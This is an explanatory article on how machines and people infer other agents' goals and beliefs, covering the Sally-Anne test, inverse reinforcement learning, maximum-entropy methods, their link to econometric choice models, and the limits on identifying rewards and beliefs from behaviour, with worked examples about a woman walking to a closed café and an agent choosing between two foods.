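# Inferring other agents' goals and beliefs with meta-learning and inverse reinforcement learning, in simulation and with people

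## What it means to model another agent's goals and beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict what they will do. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists have since tried to give programs a version of this ability. One of their main methods, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), assumes a model of how agents choose their actions and uses it to infer what they want from what they do. Another, meta-learning, trains a neural network on the behaviour of many agents so that it can model a new agent from a few observations.

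In this field, an agent is any program, animal or person that acts. The observer is the system or person that watches the agent and infers its goals or beliefs. In the best-known test of theory of mind, the observer is a child.

### The Sally-Anne test

In 1983, Wimmer and Perner devised a puppet play to test whether young children understand that someone else can be wrong about the world. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls in the version that became famous, described in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

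A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child followed the story. All 61 children answered both of these questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschool children without a diagnosis passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was, even on a second trial in which it was in the experimenter's pocket.

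We would expect that error from an observer who predicts Sally's behaviour from the state of the world and ignores her beliefs. It shows up only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, the same observer would have answered correctly, and the experimenter could not have distinguished children who consider Sally's beliefs from those who don't.

### A walk to a closed café

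For example, a woman leaves home and walks towards a café, unaware that it closed last week. Her neighbour, who has read the notice on the café's door, watches her go. The woman is the agent and the neighbour is the observer.

The state of this small world at any moment is her position and whether the café is open. Her action at each corner is to go straight on, turn left, turn right or turn back. Her trajectory is the sequence of states and actions. Her policy is the rule, possibly random, by which she picks an action in each state. Her reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much she values it, such as a large positive number for coffee and a small negative one for every street she has to walk. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, treat these numbers as the formal counterpart of desires,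 though some researchers read a reward function as a goal and others as an intention.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. Most versions also include a discount factor, which makes rewards count for less the later they come. The best policy in an MDP collects the most reward over time.

An agent in a plain MDP sees the whole state, so the woman would know from her kitchen that the café had closed and would not set out. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state and must act on a belief about the rest. This belief assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

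An invented example shows how such a belief affects her choice. Coffee is worth 10 points to her, and each street she walks subtracts 1. The first café is three streets from her home, and a second, which is certainly open, is four streets away in the opposite direction. If she goes to the first café and it is open, she ends with 7 points. If it is closed and she walks the seven streets to the second, she ends with 0. Going straight to the second gives her 6. Trying the first café is therefore the better choice only if she thinks the chance that it is open is above six in seven, or about 86%.

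A neighbour who knew her rewards could thus learn from her first few steps that she is quite sure the café is open. Without knowing them, the neighbour would learn much less, because the same steps would also fit a woman who gives the café even odds of being open but values its coffee at more than 15. Different combinations of desires and beliefs can explain the same action. Jara-Ettinger concludes in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer must consider several explanations and weight each by how well it accounts for the behaviour.

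Jara-Ettinger also points out that the POMDP is an awkward model of how people infer one another's beliefs, because its beliefs cover every possible state of the world. An observer who uses it has to judge complete descriptions of what the agent believes, whereas people consider only parts of them. The neighbour wonders whether the woman has heard about the café but doesn't consider whether she knows the speed of sound.

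### Predicting an action, a goal or a belief

The neighbour might try to work out what the woman will do next, what she wants, or what she believes. Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting the others right.

Suppose the neighbour has seen her turn left at the gate every morning for a year. The neighbour can reliably predict that she will turn left again without knowing that she wants coffee. If roadworks close the street on the left, her habit no longer predicts her route, but a neighbour who knows she wants coffee can work out the detour. Arora and Doshi (2018) make the same point about programs in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. The neighbour also needs to consider what she believes. A neighbour who combines her goal with the true state of the street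 will expect her to head for the second café, and will be wrong for the same reason the sixteen children were wrong about Sally.

Machines can succeed at the first task alone. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) began with agents that drew each move from a fixed set of probabilities, regardless of their surroundings. Such agents have no goals or beliefs, but the network still learned to predict their next moves about as well as the laws of probability allow, a result the researchers described as unsurprising.

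A program can sometimes do better by predicting another agent's actions directly than by inferring its goals. Langley and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, describe a comparison of programs for an autonomous car that has to deal with a human-driven one. One program inferred the other driver's goals and planned around them. Another used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The goal-inferring program did better when data were scarce, but the direct predictor overtook it once there were enough data.

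These abilities have been hard to distinguish by behaviour alone ever since Premack and Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind". They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She may have been completing a sequence of events familiar from her own life, or she may have seen that the actor wanted the bananas and picked what she would have done in the same place. Premack and Woodruff favoured a third explanation, that she attributed to the actor both a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it. They admitted that this experiment could not show which explanation was right, and proposed further experiments that might.

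Povinelli and Vonk defend the sceptical reading in *Chimpanzee minds*. They suggest that a chimpanzee could group pursed lips and bristling hair under something like "threat display", learn that a charge tends to follow, and get out of the way without thinking about the other animal's mind. Thirty years after the original question, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite later experiments suggesting that apes do understand false beliefs, based on measures such as where an ape looks in anticipation. Whichever view of apes is right, the dispute shows that an observer could in principle understand goals without understanding false beliefs.

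Predicting behaviour well is weak evidence of theory of mind unless the test includes cases in which habit, goal and belief lead to different predictions. The field has no settled standard for what counts as good evidence. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticises researchers for building partial models without first defining what they were trying to build. Cuzzolin requires that a machine be able to explain why an agent acts as it does, which ordinary trajectory prediction cannot do.

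### Inverting a model or learning the inference

An observer that uses IRL begins with a model of decision-making, usually that the agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward, with some noise. The model predicts behaviour from rewards, and the observer inverts it to find a reward function that explains the behaviour. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem and named it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first algorithms and showed that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Most IRL methods since then, as Langley and colleagues note, have assumed that the agent has a roughly correct picture of its world. Work in cognitive science added beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how people infer an agent's beliefs and desires together, and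 *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the agent can perceive. Their method, Bayesian inverse planning, computes the probability of each combination of goal and belief from how well it explains the observed actions. In 2019 Jara-Ettinger connected the two lines of work by describing theory of mind itself as IRL. Since then, the term "IRL" has been used both narrowly, for inferring rewards alone, and broadly, for inferring beliefs as well.

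Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to avoid building a model of the agent by hand. They used meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that a new one can be learned from little data. In their work, each task is a new agent. Their network, the ToMnet, receives some of a new agent's past behaviour and must predict what that agent will do in a new situation. During training, the network's weights come to encode what the agents have in common. The network also computes a short list of numbers from each agent's past behaviour to represent what distinguishes that agent from the others. Rabinowitz and colleagues liken the weights to a prior in Bayesian statistics (what one expects before seeing any evidence) and the list of numbers to a posterior (what one expects afterwards). After training, the network can model a new agent quickly, without the heavy computation of classical IRL,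 but the training takes a lot of data. Jara-Ettinger gives a figure of 32 million examples for goal inference at the level of a six-month-old infant, who would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day to learn the same way.

IRL therefore goes wrong when the agent does not make decisions the way the model assumes, while a meta-learned observer goes wrong when the new agent is unlike those it trained on. Both risks are greater with people, because nobody has a complete model of how people decide, and researchers cannot generate human training examples in bulk as they can with simulated agents.

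### What is simulated

Much of the evidence on both methods comes from simulation, but a study can simulate the agent, the world it acts in, or the record of its mental states without simulating the other two.

An agent is simulated when it is a program that the researcher wrote or trained to choose actions. A world is simulated when it runs in software, and either a program or a living agent can act in it. Neuroscientists have used a task in which the subject catches fireflies in virtual reality. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) uses the same task with simulated agents and infers their beliefs.

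To check an inference about a belief, a researcher needs a record of what the agent believed. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their artificial agents to report where they believed each object was, and used those reports both to teach the ToMnet about beliefs and to score its answers. They listed access to such reports among the assumptions that break down in the real world, since people don't produce them. Researchers who study people must instead rely on proxy labels, which are observable signs that stand in for a mental state, such as what a person had the chance to see or what they say. The Sally-Anne test avoids this problem by asking a child about the beliefs of a doll, Sally, which are determined by the story.

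These distinctions give five kinds of study, here in order of their distance from simulation.

| Kind of study | Agent | World | Source of the "right answer" about goals and beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A mathematical definition | A formal MDP or POMDP | Stipulated | Ng and Russell on reward functions that fit the same behaviour |
| Experiments on artificial agents | A program | Usually a gridworld, a small world of squares in which the agent moves and collects objects | Read out of the program | Rabinowitz and colleagues |
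| People judging animated agents | A figure on a screen | A simple display | Human judgements, which the model should match | Baker and colleagues |
| People and animals in virtual worlds | Living | Software | What the software showed the agent, or what a person reports | The firefly task with a living subject |
| Records of real behaviour | Living | Real | Proxy labels, or nothing | Forecasting where pedestrians are headed |

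Goals remain easier to label than beliefs further down this table. If the woman ends up in the second café with a cup in front of her, a record of her walk contains a fair label for what she wanted. The same record shows her belief about the first café only because that belief was false, and only in the part before she reached the door. Had the first café been open, her path would have looked the same whether she had checked its opening hours that morning or never thought about them.

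## How inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions

The neighbour watching the woman walk to the closed café can infer something from her steps only because the neighbour already has some idea of how people decide where to walk. An observer that uses IRL needs that idea in the form of a forward model, a procedure that takes a reward function and a belief, works out how good each action would look to an agent that had them, and assigns each action a probability.

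The observer inverts the forward model by running it on each possible explanation and checking how probable that explanation makes the actions the agent took. Most of the difficulty is in running the model and deciding what to put into it.

### From rewards to actions

The forward model begins by working out what each action is worth. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the reward the agent gets now plus the reward it can expect later:

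Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. V(s′) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s′ onwards, and the sum averages V(s′) over the states the action might lead to. The V of a state equals the Q of its best action, so each value depends on the values one step later. This is the Bellman equation, and solving it for every state solves the agent's planning problem.

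A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. An observer who expected perfection would be in trouble as soon as the agent took one wrong turn, because the turn would have probability zero under the true explanation and would rule it out for good. Most observers in this literature therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

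P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The exponential turns a difference in value into a ratio of probabilities, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how consistently the agent chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect planner. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, the agent takes it 73% of the time when β is 0.5, 88% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 2.

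Ruiz-Serra and Harré derive this formula by finding the most random (highest-entropy) way of choosing that achieves a given average Q, which adds the fewest assumptions to what the observer already knows. They describe β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent. An observer who uses the formula still assumes that mistakes that lower Q a lot are rarer than mistakes that lower it a little. This is plausible for a walker choosing between two visible streets, but less so for one who has misread a sign, since a misread sign can send someone a long way in the wrong direction as easily as a short one.

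### Two foods

Bayes' rule does the rest. For each hypothesis about what the agent wants, the observer multiplies its prior probability by the probability it gives to each action in turn:

P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(a₁ | s₁, hypothesis) × P(a₂ | s₂, hypothesis) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every hypothesis and then divides each result by the total.

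Suppose an agent stands on a line with food A three steps to its right and food B three steps to its left. It wants one of them and loses 1 point per step, β is 1, and there is no discounting. The observer knows all this except which food the agent wants, and considers A and B equally likely.

An agent that wants A can walk straight there in 3 steps, losing 3 points. If it steps left first, it needs 5 steps in all, because it has to walk back. Stepping right therefore has a Q value of −3 and stepping left has a Q value of −5, and the Boltzmann formula gives a step to the right a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the agent wants B, the same step has a probability of 0.12. After seeing one step to the right, the observer assigns a probability of 0.88 to the agent wanting A.

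A wrong step also loses 2 points on the next square, so each further step to the right multiplies the odds by the same factor, e² or about 7.4. After two steps, before the agent has reached anything, the odds are 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

How quickly the observer becomes this certain depends on the value it assumes for β. With β at 0.5, two steps to the right would give a probability of only 0.88. An observer who overestimates how consistently an agent acts will therefore be too sure of what the agent wants.

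### Maximum entropy

Each food in this example has only one sensible route to it. When there are several routes, the rule can give equally good ones different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good roads between two places. Roads 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later, while road 3 is separate from the start. At the first junction the agent has two equally good actions and takes each half the time, so it follows road 3 in 50% of cases and roads 1 and 2 in 25% each. The percentages change on the return trip because the junctions come in a different order.

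Ziebart and colleagues gave probabilities to whole paths instead:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, so each road has a probability of one third. A path with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

Nobody can list all the paths in a large world, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Fortunately, the observer can get the same result one step at a time by changing how the agent values a state. In place of the Q of the best action, V becomes

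V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

This formula and the earlier one for Q together form the soft Bellman equation. The new V is a softened maximum of the Q values. It almost equals the highest Q when one action is far better than the rest, but if two actions tie for best, it exceeds their Q by (log 2)/β, or about 0.69 points when β is 1. A state is therefore worth more when it leaves the agent more good options. The junction where roads 1 and 2 divide gets this bonus, so the agent heads for it twice as often as for road 3 and takes each road a third of the time. As β grows, the bonus shrinks and the equation approaches the ordinary Bellman equation.

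Whether this is an improvement depends on the agent. Ziebart and colleagues found that their rule predicted taxi drivers' routes somewhat better than the action-by-action rule. But if roads 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a fountain they passed, most walkers would probably think of them as one road, and 50–25–25 would be the better forecast.

The choice of rule also affects how quickly an observer learns. In the two-foods example, on a line that continues past both sites, a wrong step loses 1.65 points of soft value, compared with 2 points of ordinary Q value, because being farther away also gives the agent more roundabout routes to the food. An agent that wants A then steps right 84% of the time instead of 88%, and after two such steps the observer is 96% sure instead of 98%. The difference is small here, and the rest of the example uses ordinary Q values.

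The name of the method comes from the problem that the soft Bellman equation solves. The observer describes states and actions by features, such as streets walked and hills climbed, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It then looks for a policy that has the same average feature counts as the agent's trajectories. Many policies do, and the observer picks the most random of them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the modern version as follows:

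maximise E_π( −Σ_t γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

subject to E_π( Σ_t γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ) = the average feature counts in the observed trajectories

E_π is the average over the trajectories that the policy π would produce. −log π(aₜ | sₜ) is large when the action taken had low probability under the policy, so its average measures how unpredictable the policy is. φ is the list of features. The constraint requires the imagined agent to climb as many hills, on average, as the real one. Without this constraint, the solution would be an agent that moves at random.

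The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a penalty weight to each constraint, and these weights are the weights in the reward function. The algorithm starts with guessed weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates how many hills an agent with those rewards would climb per trip on average. If the simulated agent climbs two hills per trip and the real agent climbs one, the algorithm lowers the weight on hills and repeats the calculation. When the averages match, the weights are also the ones that make the observed actions most probable. Gleave and Toyer note that a neural network can replace the weighted sum. The entropy argument then no longer justifies the result, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

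The quantity being maximised is called causal entropy, because the agent's choice at each moment depends only on what has happened so far. This restriction matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. The 2008 formula weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes, so the best outcomes dominate. For example, an agent choosing between a sure 0 and a coin toss that brings either +2 or −10 would take the coin toss 79% of the time under the 2008 formula. The causal version averages the rewards before taking the exponential and gives 2%. An observer using the older formula would have to invent a dislike of the coin toss to explain why a sensible agent kept refusing it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) also uses the causal entropy principle, to model very large populations of agents.

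Maximum-entropy IRL produces a single reward function. That is enough for a robot copying a demonstration, but it is a drawback for theory of mind, because the neighbour also wants to know how likely the other explanations are. Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It assigns a probability to every reward function, just as the observer of the two foods assigns one to each food. Bayesian IRL has been hard to scale up. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer knew of it working only in fairly simple settings such as small MDPs, whereas maximum-entropy methods had already learned to control simulated robots.

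### The same formula in econometrics

Economists had reached the same formula two decades before Ziebart and colleagues, but they explained differently why behaviour looks random. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to choices whose consequences unfold over time, an approach now called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this approach with IRL and finds the two nearly identical mathematically.

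The agent in Rust's model always takes the action with the highest total of two terms. The first is a value Q(s, a) that the observer can calculate, and the second is an extra term ε(a) that only the agent knows. The extra term might reflect sore feet or a wish to walk by the river. If the extra terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, then the probability that a given action has the highest total is exactly the Boltzmann formula. The parameter β is the inverse of the spread of the extra terms, and averaging over them turns the ordinary Bellman equation into the soft one.

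When an agent that wants food A steps left, researchers can explain the step in several ways. In Bayesian IRL, the agent made a mistake. In maximum-entropy IRL, it has a taste for variety, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness in their own choices for its own sake. In econometrics, it had a private reason worth at least 2 points at that moment. The maximum-entropy and econometric models give every action the same probability, so no record of actions could show which is right. This doesn't matter for forecasting the agent's next step, but it does for understanding the agent's mind, because a taste for variety and a private reason are quite different motives.

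Rawat and Rust also acknowledge that the assumptions about the extra terms are restrictive and made largely for computational convenience. One is that the terms are independent from one moment to the next. Sore feet violate this assumption because they last all afternoon and push every choice in the same direction. An observer who treats each choice as independent evidence will mistake their effect for a lasting preference.

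### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

In the two-foods example, the forward model takes only a few lines of arithmetic because the best route is obvious. In general, the observer has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. With ten possible values for each of three foods, there are 1,000 reward functions. Maximum-entropy IRL tests fewer because it moves step by step towards a good one, but it still solves the soft Bellman equation again after every adjustment of the weights. Rust's original estimation method also nests a planning problem inside a search for the best-fitting rewards.

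Each of these problems can be large. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one pass of the simplest planning algorithm is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions and 1,000 states, that is about four million operations per pass, and the algorithm needs many passes. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation, so six quantities with ten levels each make a million states.

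Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the computation. In 1993, Hotz and Miller estimated the probability of each action directly from the data and used those estimates to avoid solving the planning problem again for each trial reward. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, runs the planner for only a few rounds between adjustments of the reward. Jara-Ettinger suggests training a neural network to estimate likely mental states quickly, then refining the estimates with a full planning model.

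Other methods are "model-free", which means that they work directly from recorded transitions between states without specifying the probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Rawat and Rust point out that if the observer uses what happened after each action to work out what the agent expected, it assumes that the agent's expectations were correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Under it, the agent can still be unlucky, but it can't be systematically wrong about where its actions lead. An observer using this method could explain why the woman set out for a closed café only by supposing that she wanted to go there even though it was closed.

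### Adding beliefs

To allow for false beliefs, the observer has to make the belief part of the hypothesis. Baker and colleagues do this by modelling the agent as a POMDP planner that updates its belief as it sees more. For a single action, their version of Bayes' rule is

P(beliefs, desire, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

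On the right-hand side, P(action | new belief, desire) is the Boltzmann formula again, with Q values that depend on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. P(new belief | percept, old belief) describes how the agent updates its belief after seeing something, which Baker and colleagues assume it does rationally. P(percept | situation) describes what the agent can see from where it stands, which in their model is everything in its line of sight in any direction. The last term is the observer's prior over what the agent believed at the start, what it wants and how the world is arranged.

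The situation is one of the unknowns because the observer may not be able to see everything either. If someone walks behind a building and doesn't return, an observer who can't see back there can infer that something there is probably worth staying for.

Over a longer trajectory, the observer repeats the calculation at every step. Baker and colleagues hold the agent's desires fixed while its beliefs change, and they give it a small penalty for each step. Without that penalty, the observer could infer very little from a detour about what the agent hoped to find there.

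Adding beliefs makes planning harder because the agent has to plan from every belief it might hold, as well as from every state it might be in, and beliefs are probabilities that can take any value between 0 and 1. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that computing the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general. They used approximate solvers, which were good enough for their small worlds, and they note that modern solvers can handle some problems with millions of states.

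### The two foods with a possible false belief

Another difficulty arises even on a line with two foods, and more computing power would not remove it. Food A is still on the right and food B on the left, but there is now a 10% chance that the agent believes they are swapped, regardless of which food it wants.

The observer now has four hypotheses. The agent may want A and know where A is (prior probability 0.45), want A and think A is on the left (0.05), want B and know where B is (0.45), or want B and think B is on the right (0.05). An agent that wants A and knows where A is behaves exactly like one that wants B and thinks B is on the right. Both step right with probability 0.88, and the other two do so with probability 0.12.

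| Steps to the right | P(wants A) if the agent surely knows where the foods are | P(wants A) with a 10% chance of a false belief | P(false belief), desire unknown | P(false belief), agent known to want B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.100 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.100 | 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.978 |

Because the agent may have a false belief, the observer can learn only so much about its desire. The probability that the agent wants A never passes 0.90, however long the line is and however many steps the agent takes. Each step to the right lowers the probability of the two hypotheses in which the agent should be heading left, but the relative odds of the two in which it should be heading right stay at nine to one, as in the prior.

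The observer learns nothing about whether the agent's belief is true. A step to the right makes it more likely that the agent wants B and has the foods mixed up, but less likely, by the same amount, that the agent wants A and has them mixed up. The probability of a false belief therefore stays at 0.10.

The last column of the table shows the results when the observer already knows that the agent wants B. Two steps to the right now raise the probability of a false belief from 0.10 to 0.86, although the steps, the planner and the prior over beliefs are unchanged. If the observer is only 90% sure that the agent wants B, the same two steps raise the probability to 0.46.

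An observer therefore needs to know from some other source what an agent wants before inferring what it believes from its actions. In the Sally-Anne test, the story makes clear that Sally wants her marble. Rawat and Rust describe a case from professional tennis, in which economists inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. The economists could do this because they assumed that servers want to win and restricted the form the beliefs could take.

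Sometimes the agent's later actions provide the knowledge the observer was missing. Suppose the agent's third step brings it to the right-hand site, where it sees food A and so knows where both foods are. It then turns round and walks left. If each step away from food A again has a probability of 0.88 for an agent that wants B and 0.12 for one that wants A, the first step back raises the probability that the agent set out with a false belief from 0.10 to 0.45, and the second raises it to 0.84. The walk back shows that the agent wants B, which lets the observer reinterpret the walk out. Baker and colleagues suggest that people might reason in this order, working out the desire from the whole path and then using it to infer the agent's initial belief.

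## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

In the example of the two foods, the agent could walk to the right forever without showing whether it had the foods mixed up. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one explanation. Research on identifiability therefore usually starts by assuming unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can count how often an agent takes each action in each state, and that these frequencies converge on the agent's policy if it keeps returning to every state. The observer can then predict the agent's next action as well as anyone could, but may still not know why the agent acts as it does.

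### Forty thousand unknowns

The probabilities that a policy gives to the actions in a state add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. A policy over |S| states and |A| actions therefore has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, or 300 for 100 states and 4 actions.

The observer wants to use these 300 numbers to infer everything that produced them. The reward function alone has 400 numbers, one for each action in each state. The agent's beliefs about where each action leads add 39,600 more, because each of the 400 state-action pairs has a probability for each of the 100 possible next states, and 99 of those probabilities are free. The discount factor brings the total to 40,001. Rawat and Rust count slightly differently and their formula gives 40,301, but either way the observer is short by about 40,000 numbers.

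The beliefs counted here are about the rules of the world. The woman's belief that the café is open can be one of them, because it implies that walking through the door leads to coffee.

Researchers usually remove most of the unknowns by assumption. They assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real rules, which the observer can measure, and they often treat the discount factor as known too. That leaves 400 rewards to work out from 300 numbers, a shortfall of one number per state. Cao and colleagues proved that the missing number is the value of the state. Whatever values the observer picks for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The policy shows which actions the agent prefers in a state, but not how good it is for the agent to be in that state.

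An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its reward. Its policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because every action would then be equally good.

### The left road and the café

A woman's gate opens onto two roads, the left one leading to a café and the right one to a library. She turns left on 88% of mornings. If β is 1, the Boltzmann formula implies that turning left is worth 2 points more to her than turning right.

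Let x be how much more she enjoys the left road than the right one, and y how much more she values the café than the library. The observer knows only that x + y = 2. She may prefer the café and not care about the roads, or she may like the left road and not care where it leads. She may also dislike the café but like the left road enough to go there anyway.

The general version of this trade-off is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Rawat and Rust write it like this:

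r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here h assigns each state a number, which the observer can choose freely. The new reward r_h adds h(s′), discounted by one step, when the agent heads towards state s′, and subtracts h(s′) when the agent acts there. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for the h of the starting state, which the agent's actions can't affect. The new reward therefore produces the same policy as r. If the woman's true values are x = 0 and y = 2, an h that is 5 points higher for the café than for the library changes them to x = 5 and y = −3.

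Taken to its extreme, shaping gives a reward function that anyone can write down without thinking about the agent at all. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability:

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Shaping produces this result when h is the agent's own value function V and β is 1. The left road is then worth log 0.88, or −0.13, and the right road −2.13. The café and the library are both worth 0, because the woman has only one thing to do in each, and log 1 = 0. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits her behaviour perfectly, but it explains her turning left only by a preference for turning left.

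This matters only when the world changes. Suppose the town rebuilds the junction so that the left road leads to the library and the right road leads to the café, and the woman knows this. The log-odds of her turning left are now x − y.

| Explanation | Turns left before the change | Turns left after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the café (x = 0, y = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Likes the left road (x = 2, y = 0) | 88% | 88% |
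| Loves the left road, prefers the library (x = 5, y = −3) | 88% | over 99.9% |

The way the observer writes the reward down determines whether shaping can change the best policy in a new world. Ng and colleagues attached the bonus to the state in which the agent actually arrives. Cao and colleagues explain that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every world, because a bonus for arriving at the café moves with the café. The formula above instead averages the bonus over the places where each action used to lead. This turns the bonus for reaching the café into a bonus for turning left, which stays with the left road after the town has rebuilt the junction.

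Rawat and Rust describe this problem in a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". One learning method produced a reward that depended on how the ant's body worked during training, and the ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second method learned the reward separately from the shaping term, and the ant learned a new way to crawl. However, the proof that the second method finds the right reward requires a deterministic world and a reward that depends only on the state. In the woman's case, that means assuming from the start that x = 0.

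Some predictions are reliable even though the reward remains unknown. If the town doesn't change the junction but puts a toll worth 1 point on the left road, she will turn left 73% of the time under every explanation in the table. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain classes of what-if questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. An observer who only needs to answer such questions doesn't need to know the agent's real motives.

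### A second world

We can make up the shortfall by assuming that the observer knows the reward of one action in every state. In the world with 100 states, this removes 100 unknowns and leaves 300, which the policy then determines exactly. The assumption is sometimes natural, as with someone reading a novel in instalments, who can always stop, and we might set the value of stopping at zero. But if the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward fits the behaviour just as well as the true one, so we could not detect the mistake with more data from the same world.

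Watching the agent in a second world gives the observer more information. If the woman turns left 88% of the time before the town rebuilds the junction and 12% of the time afterwards, the observer has two equations, x + y = 2 and x − y = −2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 2, so she wants the café.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. They consider two worlds with the same states, actions and rewards but different rules or discount factors. With 100 states and 4 actions, comparing the policies from the two worlds gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the value of each state in each world. The equations determine the reward, except for a constant added everywhere, if the worlds differ enough that any other change to the reward would alter the policy in at least one of them. The equations may also have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both policies.

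Observing a patient person and an impatient person in the same town can replace observing behaviour in two different environments, provided the two people want the same things. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for this case. An experimenter can also design the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse, and show that a small number of environments is enough if the psychologist can choose them without restriction.

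When the worlds are nearly the same, the equations still have one solution, but small errors in the data change it a lot. Suppose that instead of rebuilding the junction, the town has roadworks on one day in twenty that divert each road to the other's destination, and the woman can't tell in advance which days. The log-odds of a left turn change from x + y to x + 0.9y. An error of 0.1 in measuring either value puts the estimate of y off by 1.

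The bigger weakness for theory of mind is that the observer must know what the agent believes in both worlds. If nobody has told the woman about the new junction, she will go on turning left 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows about it will write x + y = 2 and x − y = 2. Seeing the second world will then make the observer more confident in the false conclusion that she strongly prefers the left road and is indifferent to coffee.

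### Tasks with a known reward

An observer who already knows that she wants the café and doesn't care about the roads can avoid that mistake. Let b be the probability she gives to the left road leading to the café. The log-odds of a left turn are then 2(2b − 1). If she turns left 88% of the time after the change, b must be 1, so she is sure that nothing has changed. If she turns left 73% of the time, b is 0.75. As with the two foods, this inference works only because the observer already knows what she wants.

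*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this idea into a general method. An observer first watches the agent perform tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and looks for a set of beliefs about the rules that would explain the agent's actions. It then uses those beliefs to infer the agent's rewards on other tasks.

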